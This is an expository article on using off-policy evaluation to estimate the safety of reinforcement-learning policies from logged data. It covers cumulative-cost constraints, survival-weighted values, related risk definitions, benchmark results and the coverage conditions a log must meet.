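# Estimating the safety of a reinforcement-learning policy from logged data by off-policy evaluation

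## Policies, logged data and the evaluation problem

Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods that use records of decisions made under one rule to estimate how a different rule would perform. It is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies systems that act repeatedly and receive a numerical reward for what they do. A hospital may have ten years of treatment records and a proposed dosing rule that no doctor has followed. A robotics firm may have months of data from a cautious controller and want to switch to a faster one that it has never used outside the workshop. Both need to estimate what the new rule would do before they adopt it. Statisticians have long studied much the same problem as the evaluation of dynamic treatment regimes, and Uehara, Shi and Kallus (2022) remark in *A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* that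 researchers in each field are often unaware of the other's work.

Most work on off-policy evaluation is about estimating average reward. Safety questions are about quantities such as how often the new policy would cause a collision or an overdose, or how long a run would last before one happened. Largely the same methods apply to both, and they are easiest to learn using rewards.

### The Markov decision process

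Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. Each time step $t = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$ has a state $s_t$, which describes the situation (a patient's blood pressure and laboratory values, a robot's position and speed), and an action $a_t$ (a dose, a motor command). The environment then yields a reward $r_t$, a number with expected value $r(s_t, a_t)$, and moves to a new state $s'$ with transition probability $P(s' \mid s_t, a_t)$. The first state is drawn from a starting distribution $\nu$.

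The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the reward depend on the past only through the current state and action. The state must therefore include anything earlier that still affects them. A state that records today's blood pressure but omits yesterday's drug breaks the assumption if the drug is still working.

An episode is one run from the first state to the end, for instance a hospital stay or a single delivery. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with later ones scaled down by a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

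$$G = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t .$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37, and a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted sum of 100. Tasks without a fixed end need $\gamma$ below 1, because otherwise the sum may be infinite.

A policy $\pi$ is the decision rule. It assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each action in each state. Two functions describe how good a policy is. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return of an episode that starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ throughout. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the first action is $a$, whatever $\pi$ would have preferred, and $\pi$ takes over from the second step. The two functions determine each other:

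$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a), \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s').$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives the Bellman equation for $Q^\pi$, in which an action's value equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Because the equation concerns single transitions, an analyst can fit a Q-function to it from scattered steps without seeing a complete episode under $\pi$. Averaging $V^\pi$ over the starting distribution gives a single value for the whole policy, $J(\pi)$.

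### Two policies and one log

The behaviour policy $\pi_b$ is the policy that was acting when the data were recorded. The target policy $\pi$ is the one whose value or safety we want to know. Uehara and colleagues call the target policy the "evaluation policy", and Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, also calls the behaviour policy the "logging policy". The behaviour policy can be human decision-making, such as the doctors' decisions in hospital records.

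The log is a set of $n$ episodes $\tau_1, \ldots, \tau_n$, each a sequence of states, actions and rewards. Leaving aside random noise in the rewards, an episode $\tau$ of $T$ steps has probability

$$p_{\pi}(\tau) = \nu(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

under the target policy, and the same expression with $\pi_b$ in place of $\pi$ under the behaviour policy. The evaluation problem is then to

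$$\text{estimate } \; J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_{\pi}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{from} \quad \tau_1, \ldots, \tau_n \sim p_{\pi_b}.$$

Off-policy evaluation estimates an expectation under the target policy's distribution over episodes, using samples from the behaviour policy's distribution. This is possible because the two distributions differ only in their action probabilities. A patient's body or a robot's floor responds to a given action in the same way whichever policy selected it. Estimators either reweight the logged episodes with importance ratios (the target policy's probability of each logged action divided by the behaviour policy's) or learn a Q-function for the target policy. Both approaches need coverage, meaning that the log contains the states and actions the target policy would reach.

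An invented example shows what goes wrong if we ignore the mismatch. A delivery cart has to cross a corridor once per episode and can go slowly or fast.

| Action | Reward | Chance of a collision | Share of choices, behaviour policy | Share of choices, target policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 1% | 90% | 20% |
| Fast | 2 | 10% | 10% | 80% |

A typical log of 1,000 crossings contains 900 slow ones with 9 collisions and 100 fast ones with 10. The average logged reward is 1.1 and the logged collision rate is 1.9%. Both figures are accurate for the behaviour policy, but the target policy would earn 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8 per crossing and collide in 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2% of them. Using the logged collision rate as an estimate for the target policy would understate its collision rate by a factor of more than four.

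With one decision per episode, the correction is easy. We weight each action's logged collision rate by how often the target policy chooses that action, then add the two results. Longer episodes are harder because actions also change which states come next. Suppose a fast crossing brings the cart into the loading bay while the bay is still crowded, and a slow one brings it there after the bay has emptied. In 1,000 runs, the behaviour policy meets the crowded bay 100 times and the target policy 800 times. Correcting only the mix of actions inside the bay would not be enough, because the target policy also meets the crowd eight times as often.

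### Bias, variance and consistency

An estimate $\hat{J}$ computed from a log is random, because another log from the same behaviour policy would have given a different estimate. Its bias is the average error over repeated logs, $\mathbb{E}[\hat{J}] - J(\pi)$. Its variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their average. The mean squared error, the usual summary of accuracy, is the squared bias plus the variance. An estimator is consistent if it converges to the true value as the log grows without limit.

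In the cart example, if the log is held at 900 slow and 100 fast crossings, the plain average of logged collisions has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 0.4 percentage points, but a bias of −6.3 points. Weighting the slow and fast collision rates by the target policy's proportions removes the bias but raises the standard deviation to about 2.4 points, because the estimate then depends almost entirely on the 100 fast crossings. A log ten times as long would cut both standard deviations by a factor of about three. As the log grows, the plain average converges on 1.9%, which is wrong, while the weighted estimate converges on the correct rate, so only the weighted estimate is consistent.

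Real estimators face the same trade on less friendly terms. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, complained that the general methods of the time had either uncontrolled bias or high variance, and much of the later work has tried to escape that choice. It also matters in what sense the log grows. Uehara and colleagues point out that when the transition probabilities stay the same over time, a single very long episode can be enough for consistent estimation; when they drift, or depend on the whole history, the number of episodes has to grow. (Causal inference uses "consistency" for something unrelated, the assumption that the outcome on record is the one that the recorded action would produce.)

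### Running, simulating and learning

The alternative is to run the target policy and average its returns. The plain average is unbiased because the returns come from the policy being evaluated. The only drawback is that the policy has to act in the world.

A simulator avoids that problem. Rawat says reinforcement-learning researchers have traditionally enjoyed "simulator omnipotence" because they can produce millions of episodes from the policy under study at almost no expense. But if the simulated floor has more grip than the real one, the estimated collision rate will be wrong however many crossings are simulated. Logged data have the opposite problem, since they come from the real floor but from another policy.

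Offline reinforcement learning uses the same kind of log and is easy to confuse with off-policy evaluation. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it as learning from previously collected data without collecting any more online. It produces a new policy, whereas off-policy evaluation takes an existing policy and produces a numerical estimate of how it would perform. The two are often done in sequence. A policy chosen because it scored best on a log will tend to look better on that log than it really is, so it is wise to hold back some of the data for the evaluation.

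Few practitioners would rely on an off-policy estimate alone. Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *SCOPE-RL*, a paper on a software library for these methods, call it imprudent to choose a policy for deployment using only such estimates. They describe a workflow that uses the estimates to shortlist policies and online A/B tests (live trials of the candidates against each other) to choose among them. This is sound advice for a recommendation system. When a policy could cause physical harm, however, the live trial is what evaluators hoped to avoid. A good estimate can make that trial smaller or better guarded but will seldom make it unnecessary.

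### Why safety needs the method and strains it

Uehara and colleagues name health care, education and robotics among the fields where experiments may be expensive, risky or unethical, so a new policy has to pass an evaluation on historical data before anyone tries it. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, likewise connect the interest in new estimators with plans to use reinforcement learning in safety-critical situations. A trial can cause the harm it is supposed to measure. Measuring the cart's 8.2% collision rate by direct trial, with a standard error of one percentage point, takes about 750 crossings and causes about 62 collisions. This may be tolerable when the harm is a cart collision, but not when it is an overdose.

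When accidents are serious, the log is a poor place to look for harm because the people or controllers who produced it were usually careful. It therefore contains few accidents and little of the behaviour that leads to them. Suppose one fast crossing in a thousand injures somebody. The log's 100 fast crossings would have about a 90% chance of including no injuries, in which case an estimate based on injury counts would be exactly zero. Yet the target policy would more likely than not injure at least one person over its next 1,000 runs.

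Kiyohara and colleagues make a related point about self-driving cars, where catastrophic accidents matter even at probabilities below 0.1%. Expected return, the standard target of off-policy evaluation, can hide such events almost completely. Their library therefore also estimates the whole distribution of returns, which gives the probability that a run's return falls below any chosen level. This describes the risk better, but it adds no accidents to the log, and the data are thinnest at the low end of the distribution, where the accidents are.

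### Violations and cumulative cost

Rewards often leave safety out, or bury it in a sum with everything else. A common remedy is to record a second signal. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write it as $c(s,a) \ge 0$, the size of the violation at each step, with zero meaning that nothing was wrong. It can be a plain flag for a collision or a graded quantity, such as how far a joint's torque exceeded its limit. The usual way to constrain a policy with this signal is to cap its cumulative cost, the expected discounted sum of violations:

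$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d ,$$

where $d$ is a budget that the designer sets. A Markov decision process with such a limit is a constrained Markov decision process. Since $c$ merely takes the place of $r$, everything above carries over. There is a value function and a Q-function for cost, and if the log records the violations (or enough to reconstruct them), estimating $J_c(\pi)$ is the same evaluation problem.

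Two features of $J_c$ can make it a misleading measure of safety. First, it is an expectation, so it does not distinguish a policy that commits one unit of violation in every run from one that commits a hundred units in one run out of a hundred. Ignoring discounting, both have an expected cumulative cost of 1. Second, discounting reduces the weight of late harm as well as late reward. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 100 counts 0.37 times as much as one at the start.

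Milosevic and colleagues also object to the idea of a budget. They argue that adding up violations is natural for fuel or total exposure to something harmful, but less so for a walking robot's limits on force and torque, where a violation is a sign that the gait is deteriorating and does not draw on an allowance that could be used elsewhere. For such cases they propose a survival-weighted value, which counts reward only until a violation ends the run.

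## What a survival-weighted value measures

A violation does not have to end a run for certain. To allow for degrees, Milosevic and colleagues give every state and action a continuation probability $\alpha(s,a)$, the probability that the run still counts after action $a$ in state $s$. The strictest choice sets $\alpha$ to 1 where there is no violation and to 0 where there is one. The choice in all their experiments is softer:

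$$\alpha_\lambda(s,a) = e^{-\lambda c(s,a)} .$$

Here $c$ is the size of the violation, and the designer chooses $\lambda$ to set how harshly violations count. At $\lambda = 1$, a violation of size 0.1 leaves a continuation probability of 0.90, and one of size 3 leaves 0.05. Engineers were already cutting training runs short after violations, and Milosevic and colleagues do not claim that idea. They use a framework they call stochastic decision horizons to work out which safety problem the practice solves.

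### The definition and its Bellman equation

Imagine a biased coin toss after each action, which comes up "continue" with probability $\alpha(s_t,a_t)$. The run counts at step $t$ if every toss up to and including that step came up "continue". For a given sequence of states and actions, the probability of this is the product of the continuation probabilities, $w_t = \alpha(s_0,a_0)\,\alpha(s_1,a_1)\cdots\alpha(s_t,a_t)$. Multiplying each reward by that product gives the survival-weighted value:

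$$J_\alpha(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\, w_0 r_0 + \gamma\, w_1 r_1 + \gamma^2 w_2 r_2 + \cdots \big].$$

The product includes the current step, so if an action ends the run, neither its own reward nor any later reward counts. The formula uses the coins' probabilities directly, so there is no need to toss them.

The corresponding Q-function satisfies a Bellman equation of the usual form:

$$Q_\alpha^\pi(s,a) = \alpha(s,a)\, r(s,a) + \gamma\,\alpha(s,a) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q_\alpha^\pi(s',a').$$

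This equation replaces the reward in the ordinary equation with $\alpha r$ and the discount with $\gamma\alpha$. A violation therefore penalizes the policy through both the present reward and the weight of everything that follows. Methods that estimate an ordinary Q-function from a log can estimate this one after the same two substitutions.

The equation has exactly one solution because its right-hand side is a contraction, an operation that brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose two guesses at $Q_\alpha^\pi$ differ by at most 1 at every state and action. When the right-hand side is applied to each, the reward terms cancel, averaging over next states and actions cannot increase the largest difference, and the factor $\gamma\alpha$ is at most $\gamma$, so the results differ by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, applying the right-hand side fifty times reduces any initial error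 by a factor of about 200 or more. Milosevic and colleagues prove the contraction for any bounded reward. Their proof needs $\gamma$ below 1 but allows $\alpha$ to equal 1 everywhere.

### A slow and a fast action

An invented example with a single state shows how the survival-weighted value behaves. The discount factor is 0.9. The action "slow" gives a reward of 1, and the episode continues with probability 0.99. The action "fast" gives a reward of 2, and the episode continues with probability 0.90. The behaviour policy picks "fast" 20% of the time, and the target policy picks it 50% of the time.

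With one state the sum is a geometric series. Write $\bar\alpha$ for a policy's average continuation probability and $m$ for its average of $\alpha r$. Then $J_\alpha = m / (1 - \gamma\bar\alpha)$. For the target policy,

$$m = 0.5 \times 0.99 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.90 \times 2 = 1.395, \qquad \bar\alpha = 0.945, \qquad J_\alpha = \frac{1.395}{1 - 0.8505} = 9.33 .$$

| | Behaviour policy (fast 20%) | Target policy (fast 50%) |
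|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discounted return, ignoring failures | 12.00 | 15.00 |
| Survival-weighted value | 9.20 | 9.33 |
| Survival probability at a random time | 0.776 | 0.632 |
| Probability of surviving 10 steps | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Probability of surviving 50 steps | 0.24 | 0.06 |

Survival weighting cuts the target policy's lead from 25% to just over 1%. The target policy's extra reward still slightly outweighs its extra failures, so it has the higher survival-weighted value even though it is clearly the less safe of the two. Anyone who saw only the values 9.20 and 9.33 might think that switching policies brings a small improvement with no loss of safety, so an evaluation has to report a survival probability next to the value.

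The ranking also depends on the discount. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the behaviour policy has the higher value, 30.5 against 21.6 for the target policy, because an early failure lowers the value more when the horizon is longer. The ranking reverses at $\gamma \approx 0.91$. Researchers often choose a discount that keeps learning stable, and here that choice would determine which policy looks better.

### Survival at a random time and at a fixed time

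The survival probability at a random time needs no new machinery. It comes from the same formula when the reward is 1 at every step and the result is multiplied by $1-\gamma$. To see why, read the discount as a clock that may stop after each step. Let it stop at a random time $T$, independent of everything the policy does, with

$$\Pr(T = t) = (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^t, \qquad t = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$$

This is a geometric distribution. The probability that the run still counts when the clock stops is the average of the survival probabilities at all the fixed times, weighted by how likely the clock is to stop at each:

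$$S(\pi) = \sum_{t \ge 0} (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\prod_{k=0}^{t}\alpha(s_k,a_k)\Big].$$

The right-hand side is $(1-\gamma)$ times the survival-weighted value of a constant reward of 1. For the target policy in the example, it is $0.1 \times 0.945 / 0.1495 = 0.632$.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the random horizon averages ten steps, but the target policy's probability of surviving a fixed ten steps is $0.945^{10} = 0.57$, lower than 0.632. The average over random horizons is higher because more than half of them last seven steps or fewer. Only about one in 200 lasts beyond 50 steps, so a policy can have a survival probability of 0.632 under this average and only a 6% chance of surviving 50 steps.

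Milosevic and colleagues give an extreme example of the gap. Suppose a policy never fails in its first $m$ steps and always fails on the next one. Its survival probability at the random time is $1 - \gamma^m$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $m = 50$, that is 0.995, even though the policy is certain to fail. A policy that meets a survival requirement at every fixed time also meets the corresponding average requirement at the random time, but the converse does not hold.

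An evaluator interested in a particular duration, such as a 50-step delivery or a three-day course of treatment, should estimate survival over that duration, which is the expected product of the continuation probabilities up to the chosen step, with no discounting. The random-time version is convenient because it satisfies a Bellman equation that does not involve the time step, and it suits tasks that end at unpredictable moments.

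Milosevic and colleagues maximise the survival-weighted value among policies whose random-time probability $S(\pi)$ is at least $\rho$, a level the designer sets. At $\rho = 0.7$, the example's behaviour policy meets the constraint but its target policy does not. The usual way to solve such a problem is to give survival a weight $\eta$ in the objective. Here that amounts to adding $\eta$ to every reward, which raises $(1-\gamma)J_\alpha(\pi)$ by exactly $\eta\, S(\pi)$. In the example, a bonus of 0.09 per step makes the two policies equal in value, and any larger bonus puts the safer one ahead.

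### When failing early looks better

The same identity shows that adding a constant to every reward can change how a survival-weighted value ranks policies. Ordinary discounted return keeps its ranking under such a shift, provided that runs never end. If both actions in the example give a reward of −1, as they might in a task where every step uses energy, the behaviour policy scores −7.76 and the target policy −6.32. The target policy scores higher because it fails sooner and so stops accumulating negative rewards. A policy that failed at once would score 0, the best possible result.

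Milosevic and colleagues therefore assume non-negative rewards. One can convert a cost $f$ between 0 and 1 into the reward $1 - f$. The survival-weighted value, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, then equals the survival probability minus the survival-weighted cost, so the constant 1 acts as an incentive to survive.

They tested how strong this incentive was on a simulated human walker with 22 muscles, whose reward was 1 minus muscular effort. They trained one set of policies on this reward and another on survival alone. In test runs the survival probabilities were 0.691 and 0.683 respectively, so removing effort from the objective did not improve survival. The value functions learned during training gave lower estimates, about 0.60 for both. They trained each version three times on a single walker model, and they do not claim that either version reached the highest survival possible.

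When rewards have mixed signs, a designer can add a constant to make them non-negative. Milosevic and colleagues added 0.1 in their benchmark experiments, which works only if no reward was below −0.1. The size of the constant also matters, since a constant of 0.09 was enough to reverse the ranking of slow and fast. A reported survival-weighted value means little unless the report also gives the constant.

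### Modelled failure and physical failure

"Survival" in this framework refers to the imaginary coin tosses, not to whether a patient lives or a robot stays upright. Milosevic and colleagues warn that a continuation failure in the model is distinct from a failure of the physical system. One limit in the walking experiments was a ground-reaction force (the push of the floor against the foot) of 1.3 times body weight. At $\lambda = 0.2$, a force of 1.8 times body weight gives a continuation probability of $e^{-0.1} = 0.90$. The model therefore assigns a 10% chance of failure to a single hard step, even though the simulated walker keeps walking afterward.

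The 22-muscle walker shows how much modelled survival can differ from staying upright. Its modelled survival probability was 0.69 at a discount of 0.99, which allows 100 steps on average, yet its episodes lasted about 922 of a possible 1,000 simulation steps. Most of the events counted as failures in the model were breaches of an operating limit while the walker was still on its feet.

The survival probability can also be too high. If the violation signal omits a hazard such as a staircase, $\alpha$ stays at 1 as the robot approaches it. Because $\lambda$ is a design choice, doubling it lowers the survival probability of every policy that commits violations, even though the policies behave as before. These probabilities are useful for comparing policies under one fixed model, but they forecast real failures only if $\alpha$ matches the actual probability of surviving a step. Estimating that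 probability requires records of actual failures, and some records end before anyone knows whether a failure occurred.

### Three related definitions

Several other quantities in the literature go by similar names, and results about one do not automatically carry over to another.

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, define risk as the probability of ever entering an error state, a dangerous state that ends the episode:

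$$\rho^\pi(s) = \Pr\big(\text{some } s_t \text{ is an error state} \mid s_0 = s\big).$$

This definition of risk has no discount and no deadline. In the slow and fast example, the risk is 1 for both policies, since an endless run that can fail at each step will eventually fail. The definition suits tasks with a natural end, such as a journey to a destination. Geibel and Wysotzki maximize value subject to a limit on risk, combining the two additively as $\xi V^\pi - \rho^\pi$. Their algorithm starts at $\xi = 0$, where only risk matters, and raises $\xi$ until the risk exceeds the limit.

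They keep risk separate because the obvious alternative, a large negative reward for accidents, produces a value that doesn't show how probable an accident is. A policy trained on such a penalty will still tend to avoid accidents. In one of their tests, a grid of squares with error states along two edges, the limit on risk was 0.13. The policy with the highest value had a mean value of 0.46 but exceeded the limit when starting from two of the 25 safe squares. The policy with the lowest risk stayed within the limit from every safe square and had a mean value of 0.442.

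Keeping risk separate also prevents negative rewards from favoring early failure. In their main application, a tank feeds a distillation column, the reward is minus the squared deviation from the desired outflow, and error states have a value of zero. If policies were judged on value alone, failing early would be a way to avoid further penalties, and only the limit on risk rules this out.

$S(\pi)$ is still related to the survival probability, through a discounted form of risk. Learning may oscillate when value is discounted and risk is not, so Geibel and Wysotzki also propose a discounted risk, which gives less weight to errors in the distant future. If we treat a continuation failure as entry into an error state, a short calculation (not in either paper) shows that this discounted risk equals $\gamma\,(1 - S(\pi))$. For the target policy, it is 0.9 × 0.368 = 0.33.

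Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, starts from the probability that an agent is alive at every step up to a fixed time, then replaces it with something easier to optimise. The reward at each step is the logarithm of that step's survival probability, and the objective is the expected sum of these rewards. Because the logarithm is a concave function, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \log \alpha_t\Big] \;\le\; \log \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\prod_t \alpha_t\Big].$$

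The left side is Yoshida's objective and the right side is the logarithm of the survival probability, so raising the objective raises a lower bound on that probability. But the objective can rank policies differently from the survival probability. Suppose policy A gives nine runs in ten a survival probability of 0.99 and the tenth a probability of 0.001, while policy B gives every run 0.60. Policy A survives 89% of the time and policy B 60%. The expected logarithms are −0.70 for A and −0.51 for B, so the log reward ranks B higher. Rare runs with almost no chance of survival lower the expected logarithm sharply, and a continuation probability of exactly zero, which Yoshida assumes never occurs, would make it minus infinity.

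A clinical version comes from Nanayakkara (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning For Survival*, which proposes a method called RL4S for patients in intensive care. Its survival Q-function is the probability that a patient leaves the unit alive, given the present treatment and the policy afterwards. Writing $h(s,a)$ for the hazard, the probability of death within the next time step, the equation is

$$Q_S^\pi(s,a) = \big(1 - h(s,a)\big)\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[Q_S^\pi(s',a')\big],$$

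with a value of 1 on release and 0 on death. This is the survival-weighted Bellman equation with $\alpha = 1 - h$, no discount, and a single reward of 1 on release. A doctor can read the result directly as a probability, which is not true of a discounted sum.

Without the discount, the equation needs another condition to be a contraction. Nanayakkara assumes that the hazard stays above some positive number in every state before release from intensive care. The assumption is plausible, but it gives a weak guarantee. The guaranteed shrinkage per update equals the smallest hazard, which can hardly be larger than the average, and deaths made up only 0.07% of the hourly states in the records Nanayakkara used. The records also don't include the hazard, so a neural network had to estimate it, and its errors carry into every survival probability calculated from it. Nanayakkara does not claim that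 the resulting policies are better than the doctors'.

### When survival determines cumulative cost

Cumulative cost, the discounted sum of violations $J_c(\pi)$, is the measure that a survival-weighted value was meant to replace. How much information does one carry about the other? The random clock helps here as well. Let $K_t$ be the undiscounted total of violations up to and including step $t$. A violation at step $k$ enters the total $K_T$ only if the clock is still running at step $k$, which has probability $\gamma^k$. The average of $K_T$ is therefore exactly the discounted cumulative cost. With exponential continuation, the survival probability is an average over the same random total:

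$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[K_T], \qquad S(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[e^{-\lambda K_T}\big].$$

To compare them, Milosevic and colleagues introduce the violation-depth profile,

$$\Omega_\pi(b) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}\{K_t \ge b\}\Big],$$

the discounted number of steps at which the running total has reached a depth of at least $b$. Multiplied by $1-\gamma$, it is the probability that $K_T$ is at least $b$. Cumulative cost is $(1-\gamma)$ times the whole area under this curve. The survival probability depends on an area in which depth $b$ has weight $e^{-\lambda b}$:

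$$S(\pi) = 1 - \lambda(1-\gamma)\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda b}\,\Omega_\pi(b)\,db .$$

At $\lambda = 1$ a depth of 10 has a weight of about 0.00005, so the survival probability barely registers anything that deep.

This loss does not matter when the probability that $K_T$ exceeds $b$ is $e^{-b/\tau}$, because the single number $\tau$ then fixes the whole curve. Cumulative cost is $\tau$ and the survival probability is $1/(1+\lambda\tau)$, so either can be computed from the other. For instance, a survival probability of 0.8 at $\lambda = 0.1$ implies a cumulative cost of 2.5. A budget $J_c \le d$ is equivalent to $S \ge 1/(1+\lambda d)$.

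Outside that case, policies with the same survival probability can have arbitrarily different mean costs. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and the total $K_T$ is always 1 under one policy, while under another it is 0 with probability 0.368 and 1,000 otherwise. Both policies have a survival probability of 0.368, but their mean costs are 1 and 632. (The resemblance to the target policy's figures in the slow and fast example is a coincidence.) Replacing the 1,000 with a million would multiply the second policy's mean cost by a thousand but leave its survival probability virtually unchanged, because a run with a total of 1,000 already has almost no chance of surviving. Milosevic and colleagues prove the general result with a two-action example of this kind.

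The two measures can also disagree when the costs are equal. Suppose again that one policy has one unit of violation in every run and another has a hundred units in one run out of a hundred, with all violations at the first step. At $\lambda = 1$ their survival probabilities are 0.37 and 0.99, so the survival measure ranks the policy with the rare, large violation higher. That ranking is reasonable when any violation ruins the run and further ones add nothing, but it is hard to defend if the units are injured people.

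A high survival probability does put a ceiling on how often large totals occur. Milosevic and colleagues show that

$$\Pr(K_T \ge b) \le \frac{1 - S(\pi)}{1 - e^{-\lambda b}} .$$

With $S = 0.95$ and $\lambda = 1$, the chance that the total reaches 3 is at most 5.3%. The bound limits how often large totals occur but not how large they can be, so checking a budget on expected cost requires a separate estimate.

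### A test on Safety Gymnasium

Milosevic and colleagues checked how often the favourable case arises in eight simulated tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark with its own cost signals and a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode. For each task, they first trained a policy without any constraint and plotted its violation-depth profile. The favourable case requires the profile to fall exponentially and the fitted curve to start at $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 at their discount of 0.99. They then trained policies on the survival-weighted value with two algorithms, VT-MPO and AS-SAC, which both add a penalty for departing from a reference policy. The penalty stops at a modelled failure in AS-SAC but continues after it in VT-MPO.

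| Task | Fitted scale $\tau$ | Discounted cost of the unconstrained policy | Starting height (100 needed) | Episode cost after survival training, VT-MPO / AS-SAC (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 96.5 | 80.1 | 80.8 | 1.6 / 0.2 |
| Ant | 51.6 | 38.4 | 76.9 | 1.3 / 0.4 |
| Hopper | 72.4 | 36.7 | 62.5 | 0.2 / 3.5 |
| CarButton | 37.7 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 303 / 311 |

In the favourable case, the scale $\tau$ would equal the discounted cost. It is within about a third of that cost for HalfCheetah and Ant, but twice the cost for Hopper and three and a half times the cost for CarButton. All four curves are almost perfectly exponential, so their shapes don't show this difference, but their starting heights do. At CarButton's starting height of 20.8, only about a fifth of runs would have a recorded violation by the stopping time, whereas the single-scale formula requires practically all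 of them to have one.

The training results partly follow this pattern. On HalfCheetah, an unconstrained version of MPO, the algorithm on which VT-MPO builds, had an episode cost of 979. Both survival-trained versions had costs below 2, but less than a third of unconstrained MPO's reward. On CarButton, both had higher costs than unconstrained MPO's 250. Training AS-SAC with different fixed values of $\lambda$ did not solve the problem. A value of 0.005 gave a reward of 11.3 at a cost of 232, and 0.1 gave zero cost and zero reward.

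CarButton is weaker evidence for the theory than it first appears, because none of the other algorithms compared met the limit there within a million steps either, so the task may just be hard. Hopper is evidence against the theory. Milosevic and colleagues label its starting height a match in their table and a mismatch in their discussion, and the twofold error in $\tau$ suggests that the discussion is right, yet both survival-trained policies stayed far below the limit. They accept that a poor profile does not rule out the training method. It only means that the simple formula should not be used to convert a survival probability into a cumulative cost. The profiles are also those of the unconstrained policies, and another policy on the same task could have a different one, so an evaluator who wanted to use the formula would need the target policy's own profile.

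The test was inconclusive for three of the other tasks because the unconstrained policies committed violations in fewer than a fifth of episodes. On PointGoal, one of these three, AS-SAC exceeded the limit after a million steps but met it after three million, with an average cost of 23.3 and a spread of 11.4 between training runs.

Milosevic and colleagues state that their framework gives no hard safety guarantee for any single action or state. A low continuation probability makes an action less attractive but leaves it available. Where certain actions must never happen, they recommend adding methods such as shielding, in which a separate monitor overrides unsafe choices, or using them instead. The slow and fast example shows why this caution is necessary, because the policy with the highest survival-weighted value, 9.47, goes fast at every step and has a survival probability of 0.47.

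## What the log must contain

Estimating survival or survival-weighted value for a new policy requires five conditions. The log must contain the actions the target policy would take and the states they lead to. The analyst must know or be able to estimate how likely the behaviour policy was to choose each logged action. The log must include a violation signal for every step. The recorded state must include everything that influenced both the action and its outcome. Finally, the environment must still respond to actions as it did during logging.

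### Coverage

Take the slow and fast actions again, with continuation probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90 and a discount of 0.9. Suppose the target policy also takes a third action, a shortcut, 10% of the time and splits the rest equally between slow and fast. The behaviour policy never took the shortcut. If $x$ is the shortcut's continuation probability, the target policy's average continuation probability is

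$$\bar\alpha = 0.45 \times 0.99 + 0.45 \times 0.90 + 0.10\,x = 0.8505 + 0.10\,x .$$

The log determines the first two terms, but $x$ could be anywhere between 0 and 1. Survival at the random time is therefore 0.36 if the shortcut always fails and 0.66 if it never fails. Over a fixed ten steps, survival ranges from 0.20 to 0.60.

Statisticians call this a failure of identification. An environment with a fatal shortcut and one with a harmless shortcut would produce logs with the same distribution, so no method can determine from the log which environment produced it. Extending the log from a thousand steps to a million makes the figures for slow and fast more precise, but the range of 0.36 to 0.66 does not change. Only data on the shortcut, or an assumption from outside the log, can narrow it. The range also depends on how often the target policy takes the shortcut. If the policy takes it 1%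 of the time, the range shrinks to 0.59 to 0.63, which may be narrow enough to act on.

Software will usually return a single number anyway. Plain reweighting of the logged episodes converges to 0.36 because the missing action adds nothing to the average, which for survival is the same as assuming the action always fails. For cumulative cost, the omission counts the shortcut's violations as zero, so the target policy may look much safer than it is. A learned Q-function extrapolates from the slow and fast actions, and its estimate could be too high or too low.

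Chen, Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, use a weaker coverage condition than usual. The log may lack an action if its Q-value under the target policy is zero, because its true contribution is then also zero. It follows from the definitions, though it is not a result in their paper, that the same exemption applies to survival-weighted values. An action with $\alpha = 0$ has a survival-weighted Q-value of zero, so the log need not include actions already known to end the run. The exemption applies separately to each quantity being estimated. An action that earns no reward and causes a large violation can be absent from a log used to estimate reward, but not from one used to estimate cost.

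### Action probabilities

Importance ratios require the behaviour policy's action probabilities. Software that chooses actions at random can store these probabilities when it chooses. If doctors chose the actions, the probabilities cannot be recorded this way, so an analyst has to estimate them, typically by training a classifier to predict the treatment from the recorded state.

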